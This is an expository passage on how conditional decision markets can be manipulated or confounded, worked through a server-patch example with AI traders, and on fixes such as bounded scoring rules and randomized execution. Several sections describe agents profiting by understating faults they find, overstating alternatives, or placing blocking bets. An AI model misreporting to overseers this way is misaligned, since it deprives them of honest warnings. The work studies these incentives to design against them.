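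Othman and Sandholm proposed scoring rules that limit the damage. One family makes the expected pay for an honest report equal to pⁿ for some n above 1. In the worst case B's price starts at zero. A trader who knows that B's true chance is q and raises the price to r then expects to earn

rⁿ⁻¹ (nq − (n − 1)r)

This is positive only if r is below qn/(n − 1). The best action can therefore be at most n/(n − 1) times as likely to succeed as the action the liar promotes. The limit is a factor of two when n = 2, and lying about patch B is no longer profitable when n is 16 or more. Another family sets the expected pay at e^(p/k), which keeps the difference between the two chances below k.

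Tighter limits make the market worse at rewarding information about actions that are unlikely to succeed. With n = 11, the liar can reduce the company's chance of success by at most a tenth. But a trader who discovers that an action priced at zero has a 0.30 chance of success earns less than two millionths of what it would earn if the action were certain to succeed. These rules also limit only lies that raise a price, so a trader can still steer the same decision by pushing another price down.

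### Understating the favourite

Chen and colleagues illustrate the downward lie with a manager who can hire one of two software developers. Market prices put the chance of finishing a project on time at 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. A trader knows that A's chance is actually 70% and that B's price is right. If the trader corrects only A's price, the manager still hires B, and the trader earns nothing because B's price was already right. If the trader also pushes B's price below 70%, the manager hires A. The trader is then rewarded for correcting A's price, and the market maker cancels the trader's false bet on B.

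With the logarithmic market maker and b = 100, that reward averages only $2.16, and the project's chance of finishing on time falls by 10 percentage points. In this case, lying upward by pushing A past 80% would lose the trader 66 cents on average, because the overshoot would cost more than the correction earned.

For the two patches, both lies are profitable. The table shows the average profit of the last trader, who finds the prices at 0.80 and 0.20 and leaves them at the values shown.

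| Strategy | Final price of A | Final price of B | Patch installed | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.80 | 0.75 | A | $0 |
| Overstating B | 0.80 | 0.81 | B | $69 |
| Understating A | 0.74 | 0.75 | B | $70 |

The downward lie earns slightly more because the trader can leave B at its correct price. The scoring rule for A's market makes no difference because its trades never count, so no version of pⁿ or e^(p/k) prevents this lie.

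A trader with bad news about the favourite can also gain by misreporting. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company choosing between investing in solar and wind energy. The market gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only 1/3. Under the quadratic rule, an honest report earns the expert nothing, because the company then chooses wind, whose price the expert left unchanged. If the expert reports solar's chance honestly but claims that wind has none, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 for having lowered solar's price.

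This matters for oversight because finding faults is much of an overseer's job, and under the max rule this market pays for a warning only if the company doesn't act on it. Suppose patch A is priced at 0.80 and patch B at 0.75, and an agent finds a fault in A that lowers its chance of success to 0.60. If the agent honestly sells A down to 0.60, the company installs B and refunds the agent's money. If the agent sells A down to only 0.76, the company installs A despite the fault, and the agent earns about $4 on average. If the agent sells A down to 0.60 but also pushes B down to 0.59, the company still installs A, and the agent earns about $10.

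### Bets that block an action

A trader with enough money can keep a good action from ever being tried by dishonestly betting heavily that it will end badly. This drives the price down so far that the decision maker chooses something else. Because the action wasn't taken, the market maker returns the whole stake, and the trader can make the same bet next time.

Suppose patch B is priced at 0.75, its true chance of keeping the server up, and patch A at 0.60. With b = 100, a trader who sells B down to 0.05 stakes $271. If the company installed B, the trader would lose the full $271 if the server stayed up, and about $170 on average. But B's price is now below A's, so the company installs A and the trader gets its $271 back.

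In an ordinary prediction market, a trader who keeps making bad forecasts loses money to better-informed traders until it can no longer move the price. A trader who makes the blocking bet avoids these losses because its forecasts are never tested. It gains nothing from the blocked market, so its profit comes from another market that pays out because of the block, as in the hiring example. If the bets on A would also pay nothing, a trader who cares only about profit has no reason to block B, although it still could.

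### The 5-and-10 problem

The blocking bet also appears in research on idealised reasoning programs. A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It gets these probabilities from an internal market in which simpler programs trade shares, each worth $1 if a particular statement is true. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant (2017) considers an agent that relies on such a market to choose between taking $5 and taking $10.

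The choice between $5 and $10 is an old puzzle about agents that reason about themselves. In the version that *5 and 10* describes, an agent knows that it always takes the larger amount. It supposes that it will take the $5, infers that $5 must be the larger amount, and takes it. The agent goes wrong in reasoning about an action it won't take, and decision markets also go wrong in evaluating actions that won't be taken.

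Garrabrant's agent measures utility as the amount taken divided by ten, so $5 is worth 0.5 and $10 is worth 1. It takes the $5 if the market's expected utility is higher given "I take 5" than given "I take 10", and otherwise takes the $10. Garrabrant then constructs a logical inductor in which one trader starts with most of the wealth and uses it to hold the expected utility of taking $5 at about 0.5 and that of taking $10 at about 0.

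The agent compares the market's estimates, 0.5 for taking the $5 and 0 for taking the $10, and takes the $5. The trader loses nothing, because its bets on the $5 were accurate and its bets on the $10 don't count. It can make the same bets with the same money in the next round, and no other trader is rich enough to move the prices much. The agent's choices converge on the $5, although taking the $10 once would refute the market's estimate.

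The example is a small decision market, with trading programs as the traders and the agent as the decision maker. Logical inductors are designed so that traders with limited computing power can't exploit their prices indefinitely. That guarantee doesn't help here, because nobody can make money from a false price in a market that never settles.

*Passing Troll Bridge* disputes part of this argument. The standard logical inductor limits each trader's bets by how much the trader could lose. Once someone proves that taking the $10 yields $10, a bet on that statement can't lose, so the limit no longer applies. A small trader could then buy enough shares to outweigh the rich one, and the agent would take the $10. The post concludes that the usual argument fails for the standard design. Its author strongly suspects that an inductor could settle on either amount, depending on the order in which proofs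 appear.

Sam Eisenstat had already pointed out in the comments on Garrabrant's post that proofs could solve the problem in this simple case. Eisenstat saw the example as standing in for harder cases, where an agent can't prove what its actions will lead to and has to generalise from experience. Software patches are one of these harder cases, since nobody can prove in advance that a server will run for 30 days without an outage.

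Another commenter suggested giving money to traders who would bet on every action, so that the market would always give each action at least a small probability. Eisenstat replied that the rich trader still wouldn't lose anything, because a voided bet costs nothing however likely the action seemed beforehand. For the trader to lose money, the agent must actually take the $10 some of the time. Randomized execution, the main proposed repair for decision markets, is based on the same observation.

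### When other traders undo the lie

A lie matters only if the false price lasts until the market closes. Whether other traders correct it depends on how much they earn by doing so, which differs greatly among the three lies. The table assumes that a later trader knows the true chances, returns the false price to its correct value and makes the last trade.

| Lie | Prices the later trader finds | True chances | Patch installed after the correction | Average profit from correcting |
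|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overstating B | A 0.80, B 0.81 | A 0.80, B 0.75 | A | $0 |
| Understating A | A 0.74, B 0.75 | A 0.80, B 0.75 | A | $1 |
| Blocking B | A 0.60, B 0.05 | A 0.60, B 0.75 | B | $170 |

A trader who raises the price of the best action profits because that action is then chosen and the bet settles. Correcting the blocking bet this way takes $134. A blocking trader therefore succeeds only if nobody with that much money and the right information trades after it, or if it is rich enough to reverse every correction. In Garrabrant's example, the rich trader owns nearly everything, so nobody else has enough money to correct the price.

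The $1 for restoring A's price is a weak incentive, since an agent might spend more than that reading the code. The liar loses only $1 if someone corrects the price and gains $70 if nobody does. It can reduce even this risk by waiting until the last moment. Rules that use prices over a longer period, such as the one in OldTek's charter, make waiting less useful, because the liar has to hold the false price while others can trade against it. These rules don't help with the overstated price of B, because nobody earns anything by correcting it.

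Chen and Kash consider two ways the market might recover even from that lie. In one, a trader has faith that the final prices will be right whatever it does. Such a trader sees no point in steering the decision, and a standard proper scoring rule rewards it for honesty. Under the max rule, however, it expects a reward only for its forecast of the best action. In the patch example, it would expect the company to install A, so it would have no reason to lie about B or to correct B's price. This faith is also hard to justify when those who trade near the close have a motive to distort the prices.

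Differences of opinion may help too. Suppose the prices are stuck at 0.80 for patch A and 0.81 for patch B, and a trader arrives who believes the true chances are 0.79 and 0.74. This trader disagrees with both prices, so it expects some profit from trading, whichever patch it thinks the company will install. Chen and Kash conclude that the market is no longer stuck, but it may still not move towards the truth. If the trader has the last word and sets both prices to its beliefs, the company installs A and the trader expects about 3 cents. If it instead lowers A to 0.79 and B to just above 0.79, the company installs B and the trader expects about 75 cents.

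Experiments with people suggest that manipulation happens less often than this theory predicts. In *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017) had online workers trade on two urns, each holding 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black. A computer played the decision maker, whose goal was to draw a black ball. The traders knew how many black balls each urn held, and their screens showed the expected payout in each market. A test of the rules excluded nearly half of the applicants. Lying paid about five times as much as honesty on average.

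In the first experiment, each participant traded alone with an automated market maker. When the computer followed the max rule, the final prices favoured the worse urn in 21.8% of cases, compared with 17.4% when it drew from both urns and there was no decision to influence. Some participants had pushed down the price of the better urn to get the other one chosen. In the second experiment, the researchers paired the participants, and the manipulation disappeared. Teschner and colleagues conclude that the problem is not substantial once another trader is present.

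The data do not fully support that conclusion. In the situations where lying could be profitable, the max rule added 5.7 points to the combined error of the two prices in the first experiment. In the second, the estimated effect was −0.6 points with a standard error of 5.0, so the true effect could still be as large as in the first. Participants also mainly used the downward lie, which a second trader has a reason to correct. With 32 black balls in one urn and 68 in the other, the safe upward lie would rarely have been profitable. AI traders may also find profitable lies more reliably than people who spent about 15 minutes on the task.

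Evidence on whether ordinary prediction markets resist manipulation is mixed, even though traders there always gain by correcting a price. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025) reports a field experiment on 817 markets on Manifold, a forecasting site, in which the researchers bet "yes" in some markets and "no" in others to distort the prices. They found that the markets could be manipulated, though those with more traders, more comments or a counterpart on another platform resisted better. Extra traders help in those markets because each can profit by correcting a false price, but in the stuck market for patch B, another informed trader would earn nothing by putting A back in front.

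## Why conditional prices can mistake correlation for effect

Even when traders are honest and well informed, their prices can lead the company to choose the worse patch. If the company tends to install patch A when the server is already in trouble, the server will do badly in those cases however good the patch is. A's price will then be low, because it reflects only those cases.

### A market that ranks the patches wrongly

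Suppose patch A is more cautious than patch B. It switches off some features, so the company's engineers prefer patch B unless they are worried about the server. The engineers know whether the server's disks are failing. The AI traders can't see this, and put the chance of failing disks at 25%. Everyone agrees on the following chances of 30 days without an outage.

| Patch | Disks healthy | Disks failing | Average over all cases |
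|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

Patch A is better whether or not the disks are failing, and the averages are the same 0.80 and 0.75 as before. The engineers install A 90% of the time when the disks are failing, but only 20% of the time when they are healthy. That makes 0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 37.5% of all cases. The disks are failing in 60% of the cases where they install A, and in only 4% of the cases where they install B. Bets on a patch settle only if the engineers install it, so the accurate prices are

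P(success | A) = 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.66

P(success | B) = 0.96 × 0.88 + 0.04 × 0.36 ≈ 0.86

B's price is 20 cents above A's, although every trader may know that A is the better patch.

Statisticians call the condition of the disks a confounder, because it influences both the choice of patch and the result. They write P(success | do(A)) for the chance of success if someone installs A regardless of the disks. If s stands for the condition of the disks, the two quantities are

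P(success | A) = Σₛ P(success | A, s) P(s | A)

P(success | do(A)) = Σₛ P(success | A, s) P(s)

The two calculations differ only in their weights. The first uses the share of failing disks among the servers that get patch A (60%), and the second the share among all servers (25%). The company needs the second result, but the market pays traders for predicting the first. With b = 100, a trader that raised A's price from 0.66 to its true effect of 0.80 would lose about $5 on average each time the engineers installed A.

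### How the argument developed

In the 2002 slides that named the problem "decision selection bias", Hanson warned that prices may contradict what traders know if the traders think the decision maker has information they lack. His later post *Decision Selection Bias* describes a board deciding whether to dismiss a chief executive. Traders know only that the company's value if the chief executive goes and its value if the chief executive stays are given by a point somewhere in an oval on a graph, with every point equally likely. The board knows the exact point and takes the better option. At the centre of the oval, the company is worth more if the chief executive goes. But the traders have to average each value over only the part of the oval where the board would choose that option, and the resulting average is higher for keeping the chief executive.

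Hanson drew ovals for many other correlations between the two values, found that few reversed the ranking, and called the problem rare. But the drawings assume that the board chooses purely on value, so they don't cover engineers who dislike one patch for some other reason, as in the server example.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 blog post by Anders_H, works through an example. Voters want to know whether electing Hillary Clinton or Jeb Bush would make a North Korean nuclear attack more likely. The world is in one of seven equally likely states, and in each of them the choice of president has no effect on whether an attack happens. An attack happens in two of the seven, so its probability is 2/7 whoever the voters elect. But Clinton wins in three states, one of which has an attack, and Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack. The conditional price of an attack is therefore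 1/3 if Clinton wins and 1/4 if Bush wins. A voter who trusted these prices would choose Bush, even though electing him would not reduce the risk. The confounder is whether a rebellion overthrows Kim Jong Un, which affects both the election and the risk of an attack.

A commenter objected that if traders already knew whether the rebellion had succeeded, the two prices would be equal. Anders_H agreed that timing matters. The bias appears when the news arrives after people trade but before the decision.

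*Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) applies the argument to a real market on Manifold. Its prices implied an 18% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine, and 5.4% if it didn't. The no-fly zone might itself be dangerous, but the prices would look the same if declaring one only revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to take other risks, such as sending tanks.

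The order of events, which Dynomight also considered, doesn't solve the problem, because an earlier event and a later one can share a cause. If traders bet on a company's share price two years after its chief executive is dismissed, a fall in the price by then can't have caused the dismissal. But a spiteful new owner might dismiss the chief executive and then ruin the company. In the server example, a later outage can't cause the installation of patch A, but failing disks can cause both.

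Dynomight later counted Abram Demski's *futarchy fix* (2017) among the forerunners of this argument. Most of that post concerns other defects, such as the profit a trader can make by causing a rare event, but it also describes a similar gap between price and probability. If money would be worth half as much after an event, a market understates the chance of that event by the same ratio.

### Letting the prices decide

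The engineers' private knowledge distorts the prices only because it affects the choice of patch. Anders_H therefore proposed that the decision maker commit in advance to following only the prices. If the company does this and the traders know nothing about the disks, installing A is no longer a sign of trouble. The prices return to 0.80 and 0.75, and the company installs A.

The commitment has a drawback. The engineers had a reason to avoid A, since it switches off features, and a market in outages doesn't measure that loss. The company would have to combine everything it cares about into a single measure, for example by subtracting a penalty for each lost feature.

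Dynomight's more basic objection was that a price can stay too high because the traders who would correct it do better not to bet. Suppose a website bans some commenters, and a moderator reads an appeal only if a market gives it more than a 25% chance of success. The price is 30%, and a trader thinks the true chance is 20%. If the trader is right, others will probably notice too, the price will fall below 25%, and the site will cancel the bet. If the trader is wrong, the bet will probably stand, so the trader does better to stay out. Here the decision depends only on the prices, but they can still change after the trader has bet.

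In 2025 Dynomight made this more precise with an example of two coins, which Hanson quotes in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. Each coin has a market in contracts that pay $1 for heads. When the markets close, someone flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the other market. Anyone who wants heads should prefer A. But if traders will learn before the markets close which side B lands on, they should pay more for B, because they will bid it up if it always lands heads and get their money back if it doesn't.

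*Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* also describes how Bolton Bailey, a Manifold user, turned this into an actual market. Under the rules, traders would learn the nature of coin B 24 hours before the market closed. In Dynomight's account, which Hanson quotes, everyone knew A was more likely to land heads, but traders still priced B far above A. By the close, the prices matched the true chances.

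The high early price follows from elementary probability. If the market always picks the right coin after the reveal, nobody will flip B unless it always lands heads, so a contract on B is worth a dollar beforehand. If the market picks the wrong coin 10% of the time, the contract is worth about 93 cents. The test shows that real traders, at least on a play-money site, take this selection into account even when it reverses the ranking. The selection did no harm here because the decision came after the reveal.

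Dynomight then changed the timing so that the bias could last until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the markets close immediately and an equal chance that someone reveals the nature of coin B. The close is therefore as likely to come before the reveal as after it. If B stays ahead until the reveal, a contract on it is worth

0.59 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.59) ≈ 0.74

The numerator is the chance that someone flips B and it lands heads, and the denominator is the chance that someone flips B at all. B's price of 74 cents is higher than A's, so an early close leads to the wrong choice. Here the wrong choice lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point, but the loss could be much larger, since by the same formula B would still have a higher price than A if its chance of heads were only 44%.

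### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that prices in both coin markets are badly biased and that following them naively would be a mistake. In both markets, traders set prices, then information arrives, and the decision maker acts on it. Hanson thinks this sequence is avoidable. He recommends letting people with inside information trade, so that prices reflect whatever the decision maker knows, and announcing the time of the decision just before making it. He also mentions choosing at random in some cases.

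If the engineers trade in the patch markets, the prices become 0.90 for A and 0.88 for B when the disks are healthy, and 0.50 and 0.36 when they are failing. The company then installs A in both cases.

When a decision might come at any time, Hanson would run a new market just before each possible moment of choice, with waiting as one of the options. In the second coin case, the contracts for flipping A or B immediately would trade at 60 and 59 cents, because no news could arrive between the price and the flip. If waiting for the reveal were possible and did no harm, it would be worth about 84 cents, since one could then flip B if it always landed heads and A otherwise. Waiting to patch a server leaves the security hole open, and the price in the third market, the one for waiting, would have to reflect that harm.

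The timing advice conflicts with rules like the one in OldTek's charter, which use prices over a longer period to make late manipulation harder. A longer period allows more news to arrive after people have traded. *Decision Selection Bias* recommends a short, announced window and higher pay for information just before it opens, to bring out news that might otherwise appear while the prices count.

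The "edt" in the title of another reply, *no futarchy doesn't have this edt flaw*, stands for evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory instead recommends the action with the best effects. The post argues that real decision makers are somewhat unpredictable, which already brings prices closer to the true effects. When Donald Trump announced new tariffs, for example, share prices moved only about a tenth as much as one would expect if the tariffs were certain to stay. Investors expected the government to respond to a fall in the market, but they still sold because it might not. If ordinary unpredictability isn't enough, the post proposes cancelling the bets 99.9% of the time and making the decision at random the rest of the time.

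Unpredictable decisions help only if their unpredictability is unrelated to the outcome. In the server example, the traders can't predict what the engineers will do, but the engineers depart from the market's advice precisely when they know something about the disks.

A commenter on the post doubted that the names of the two theories fit. The theories give different answers only in unusual puzzles, whereas conditional prices can mislead in ordinary decisions. In the server example, an engineer who follows evidential decision theory already knows the condition of the disks, so they learn nothing new about the server by choosing patch A. The traders don't know the disks' condition, so they do learn something about the server from the engineer's choice.

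### Correlations that the market creates itself

Some critics of futarchy argue that even putting the market in charge can't remove the bias, because traders' shared beliefs about what each decision means can create a new correlation. In their view, futarchy is parasitic on the organisation it governs, because traders profit by betting on the organisation's general condition while the organisation suffers from the bad decisions.

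Suppose the company always follows the prices and has no private information, and some traders find out whether the disks are failing. Suppose also that all the traders believe the company will install A only if the disks are failing. They will then price A at 0.50, its chance of success with failing disks, whether or not the disks are actually failing.

| Disks | Price of A | Price of B | Patch installed | Better patch |
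|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.50 | 0.88 | B | A |
| Failing | 0.50 | 0.36 | A | A |

The belief is self-fulfilling because the company then installs A only when the disks are failing, and every bet that settles confirms the prices. The company would install B on a healthy server even if B had only a 0.51 chance of success there and A had a 0.90 chance.

The critics say traders also have a reason to maintain such a belief. A trader with news about the disks can put all its money into the market that is likely to settle, instead of leaving half in one that the company will void. The critics also say nobody can profit by opposing the belief.

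That last claim is false in this example. Suppose a trader arrives just before the close and sees B at 0.88. That price appears only when the disks are healthy, so the trader knows that A would succeed with probability 0.90. With b = 100, it can spend $161 to raise A's price from 0.50 to 0.90. The company then installs A, the bet stands, and the trader earns about $37 on average. More generally, if the decision depends only on the final prices, someone who can see those prices learns nothing more about the disks from the decision. The critics assume the decision remains informative, but they don't show why a late trader would leave it informative.

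The trader does need to know how A performs on a healthy server, and the company has never installed it on one. An AI trader that had learned only from past settlements would put A's chance at 0.50 and not trade, while one that could work out the patch's effect from the patch's code would see the opportunity. The correction also requires a final price that one trader can move. If the company averages prices over a week, as the hackathon prototype does over its own trading period, a purchase in the last minute hardly changes the average, and an earlier buyer faces the risk of later news. The critics are therefore right about some markets that fully determine the decision, particularly those with long averaging periods or traders who know only the past record.

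### Forecasting effects with AI

If the traders can name the confounders, the company can get effects from conditional forecasts without changing how it decides. For patch A, a forecaster would estimate the chance of success with healthy disks (0.90), the chance of success with failing disks (0.50), and the chance that the disks are failing (25%). Weighting the first estimate by 75% and the second by 25% gives 0.80, the true effect.

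Anders_H considered running a separate market for each of these quantities but thought it impractical, because the number of markets grows exponentially with the number of confounders and people may disagree about what the confounders are. A commenter replied that far fewer quantities are enough when most of the factors don't affect each other directly.

AI forecasters make it cheaper to produce so many estimates. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that ten yes-or-no factors give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. Asking people for that many forecasts would be absurd, but asking an AI system just costs more money. At least one company is already trying something similar, though nobody has published a study of how well it works.

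The method still depends on choosing the right factors to control for. Dynomight, who dislikes this approach, notes that the forecaster must control for everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, and for nothing that the decision affects. Suppose A prevents outages by stopping the server from running out of memory. A forecaster that compared A and B only among servers with the same memory use would miss the benefit. A forecaster would also get the wrong answer if it didn't know that the engineers look at the disks.

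A market also can't easily reward such forecasts. Two patches and 1,024 combinations require 2,048 conditional forecasts, and each installation tests only one of them. Rewarding the final causal estimate is even harder, because nobody sees how the same server would have done with the other patch.

AI systems' conditional forecasts may themselves be unreliable. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The systems seemed not to fully understand what conditional questions meant. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement, and think AI systems are still behind the best human forecasters on these questions.

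To test causal forecasts, the institute uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. A researcher can load a saved game, change only one thing, and play on as many times as needed, which shows the effect of the change directly. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a benchmark of this kind, with pairs of game worlds that differ by one intervention. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) explains the basic procedure. AI players compete, and the benchmark freezes the game at some turn and turns its state into a written report. A language model reads the report and forecasts, for example, whether the Romans will have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60.

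Such a game can separate the question of how much money players have after a war from the question of how the war changed that amount. Suppose Freeciv's AI players mostly start wars when they are already rich. If a researcher continues a saved game many times without interfering, the Romans may end up with more money in the runs where they go to war, even if war itself is expensive. To find the effect of war, the researcher would make the Romans declare it in one set of replays and prevent it in another. A forecaster that gave the same answer to both questions would be mistaking correlation for effect, as can happen with conditional prices.

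Alexander concedes that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but sees no obvious reason why the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting should differ between the two. One reason might be that the real world has more hidden confounders. A report on a Freeciv game can list most of what matters, while traders in a patch market may never hear about the disks. *CivWorldBench* (2026), another benchmark built on Freeciv, warns that good results on it do not validate policy recommendations for human societies.

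## Choosing at random some of the time

Traders gain by steering the choice of patch because the company only tests the patch it prefers. The best-known repair is randomized execution, in which the company picks the patch at random, with a high chance for the market's favourite and a small chance for each of the others. In 2011, Chen and colleagues proved that this makes honesty each trader's best choice when each trade is considered on its own, provided that the company also scales payments in inverse proportion to each patch's chance of being picked. For example, bets on a patch with a 5% chance must win or lose 20 times the usual amount.

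### How the draw cancels out of the pay

Write dₐ for the chance that the company draws action a, and sₒ(r) for the score that a strictly proper rule gives to forecast r when outcome o happens. Suppose a trader changes the forecast for action a from rₐ to r′ₐ. If the company draws a, the trader receives

(1/dₐ) × [sₒ(r′ₐ) − sₒ(rₐ)]

and it receives nothing for its forecasts about the other actions. If the trader believes that outcome o follows action a with probability qₐₒ, its expected pay is

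Σₐ dₐ Σₒ qₐₒ (1/dₐ) [sₒ(r′ₐ) − sₒ(rₐ)] = Σₐ Σₒ qₐₒ [sₒ(r′ₐ) − sₒ(rₐ)]

The chances dₐ do not appear on the right-hand side, which equals the trader's expected pay from a set of ordinary prediction markets, one for each action, that all settle. The trader can still change these chances, but its average pay no longer depends on them, so it does best by reporting its true belief about every action.

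Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to count, students will neglect the rest. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and dividing the mark by that chance. On average, each student then gets the same mark as if the assistant had graded every answer.

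The company can wait until it sees the final prices, then choose any odds that give every action some chance of being chosen, and pay the traders based on those odds. The traders only have to trust that it will do so.

As in a prediction market, the guarantee doesn't stop a trader who expects to trade again from bluffing. Chen and colleagues show that the final prices combine everything the traders know when each piece of news concerns only one action, but they leave the general case open. Their argument doesn't cover news that the server's disks are failing, for example, because that affects both patches.

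### The patches with a 5% draw

As before, patch A is correctly priced at 0.80, and patch B is priced at 0.20 when its correct price is 0.75. A report of p still earns p − p²/2 after a success and −p²/2 after a failure. The company now picks a patch at random, with a 95% chance of picking the one with the higher final price and a 5% chance of picking the other.

If the last trader honestly raises B to 0.75, A stays in front. In an ordinary prediction market, this trade would earn 0.29 after a success and lose 0.26 after a failure. Here the company draws B only 5% of the time, and the trader then earns about 5.8 or loses about 5.2. Its average pay is

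0.05 × (0.75 × 5.775 − 0.25 × 5.225) = 0.15125

If the trader instead pushes B just above 0.80, the company draws B 95% of the time, and the trader wins or loses 0.30/0.95. Its average pay is 0.15. The table compares three payment schemes. In its last row, the trader lowers A to 0.74 and leaves B at 0.75.

| Strategy | Max rule with refunds | 5% draw with refunds | 5% draw with payments divided by d |
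|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0 | 0.0076 | 0.15125 |
| Overstating B | 0.15 | 0.1425 | 0.15 |
| Understating A | 0.15125 | 0.1436 | 0.14945 |

The middle column shows why a small random chance is not enough by itself. The honest trader now earns something, but only when the company draws B, so lying still pays almost 19 times as much. Without the division, overstating B would stop being profitable only if the company drew its less favoured patch 49.8% of the time.

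With the division, honesty earns only slightly more than lying, because the lie about B is just five points from the truth. Larger lies cost more. In the blocking bet, a trader kept a good patch from being tried by selling it from 0.75 down to 0.05, and got back the whole $271 stake. With a 5% draw and b = 100, the same bet loses $5,416 if the company draws the patch and the server stays up. The average loss is about $170 per bet.

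If the company draws the less favoured patch only 0.1% of the time, the averages stay the same but the amounts at stake are 50 times larger. The honest trader then earns 288.75 or loses 261.25 when the company draws B. In the logarithmic market, the trader gains about $132,000 or loses about $116,000, for an average profit of $70.

### Why every action needs a chance

No payment formula can remove the need for the random draw, for the same reason as with the two experts who disagreed only about patch B. If the company gives B no chance of being chosen at some final prices, a trader's belief about B can't affect its expected pay, so no formula can reward the trader for reporting that belief honestly.

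Paying everyone $5 whatever they report would remove the gain from lying, but also any reason to be accurate. Chen and colleagues prove that the division is also unavoidable. In every market that strictly rewards honesty, the part of the score that depends on the outcome must grow in proportion to 1/d.

There is a partial exception when the company consults only one expert, whose report sets the odds of each action being chosen. The company can then give some actions no chance after certain reports. But extremely close to each of those reports is another one after which every action has a chance, so Chen and colleagues doubt the exception has any practical use.

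### Why the draw also removes confounding

In the earlier example, engineers who could see the disks installed patch A mostly on failing servers, which lowered A's price from 0.80 to 0.66. If a lottery that ignores the disks chooses the patch instead, the servers that get A have failing disks no more often than other servers do.

The division by d works even if the odds depend on the disks. The engineers installed A 90% of the time when the disks were failing and 20% of the time when they were healthy. Suppose they had drawn lots with exactly those odds, and the company had divided each payment by the odds that applied. A contract paying $1 for success with A would then have been worth, on average,

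0.25 × 0.90 × (0.50/0.90) + 0.75 × 0.20 × (0.90/0.20) = 0.80

This is A's true effect. The engineers must actually draw lots, though, because if they look at the disks and then use their judgement, nobody knows what number to divide by.

A simpler design settles bets only when the action is chosen at random. One commenter on *No, futarchy doesn't have an EDT flaw* suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, everyone gets their money back and the decision maker chooses freely, with the prices as advice. If it lands on 20, a coin flip picks the action and the bets settle. *Decision Selection Bias* quotes a version that Hanson published in 2006, which uses two dice and flips a coin if both show a one.

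In this design, each patch has a 2.5% chance of a settled test whatever the prices are. Traders can't influence which bets settle, so honesty is their best choice even if payments aren't divided by each bet's odds of settling. Multiplying the payments is then only needed to make a bet that rarely settles worth a trader's time. The company can also give an action it dislikes a smaller chance of being tested, as long as the prices don't affect that chance.

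Hanson thinks deciding at random would work but "seems expensive". Occasionally skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one, so he suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a market has accepted. This should give good estimates of what happens without a change. A commenter asks whether the bets would have to be conditional on a random rejection. They would, because otherwise the price for "no change" would also cover proposals that the market itself turned down. Hanson's version doesn't prevent the blocking bet, because a proposal with a falsely low price still has no chance of being tried.

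### What the company and the traders pay

The smaller the chance of drawing an action, the more the company may have to pay when it does draw it. Chen and colleagues prove that if the chance of any action can come arbitrarily close to zero, the company's possible loss has no limit. They therefore start from the budget, in a decision rule they call approx-max. For each action, the company works out the largest amount it could owe at the final prices before any division. The minimum chance of that action is

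minimum chance = largest undivided payment / budget

The company adds up these minimum chances and gives the rest of the 100% to its favourite. If the minimums add up to more than 100%, the budget is too small for any rule of this kind.

In the logarithmic market with b = 100, raising B from 0.20 to 0.75 can cost the company $132 before dividing by the chance of drawing B. With a budget of $1,000, the company must draw B at least 13.2% of the time. With $10,000 the minimum is 1.3%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about $132,000. The average payment is $70 at every budget, so a larger budget only reduces how often the company installs the worse patch. If nobody has moved an action's price, the formula gives that action a minimum of zero, and the company has to add a small chance itself.

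The traders also take on more risk. With a 5% draw, the honest trader must be able to cover a loss of $2,326 instead of $116, and 95% of the time it neither wins nor loses anything. The theorems assume traders care only about their average profit and can pay whatever they owe. A trader with $1,000 could raise B's price to 0.51 with a 5% draw, but only to 0.21 with a 0.1% draw.

Finally, the company sometimes installs the worse patch. The expected harm is the chance of drawing that patch times the damage it does. Here the harm is tiny, since a 5% chance of drawing B lowers the server's overall chance of success from 0.80 to 0.7975. But if B instead wiped a database worth $100 million, a 5% chance of drawing it would cost $5 million on average, and a 0.1% chance would cost $100,000. To reduce the expected harm to $100, the company could draw B only once in a million times, and a trade that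 now earns at most $132 could then earn $132 million.

### The promise problem

Once the market closes, the company already has its forecasts. If the random draw then picks a patch that everyone expects to fail, installing it only does harm, so the company is tempted to ignore the draw. If traders expect the company never to install B while B is behind, they will treat B's chance of being installed as zero, whatever the company has announced, and the old manipulations become profitable again. In the earlier hiring example, the manager would sometimes have to hire the slower developer, which Chen and colleagues call "simply not credible behavior".

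Traders also can't easily check whether the company is drawing honestly. If the less favoured action has a 5% chance of being drawn in each decision, a company that keeps its promise still has a 36% chance of never drawing it in 20 decisions. If the chance is 0.1%, there is a 37% chance of never drawing it in 1,000 decisions. One remedy is for the exchange to make the draw in public and for software to carry out the result, so that nobody can intervene.

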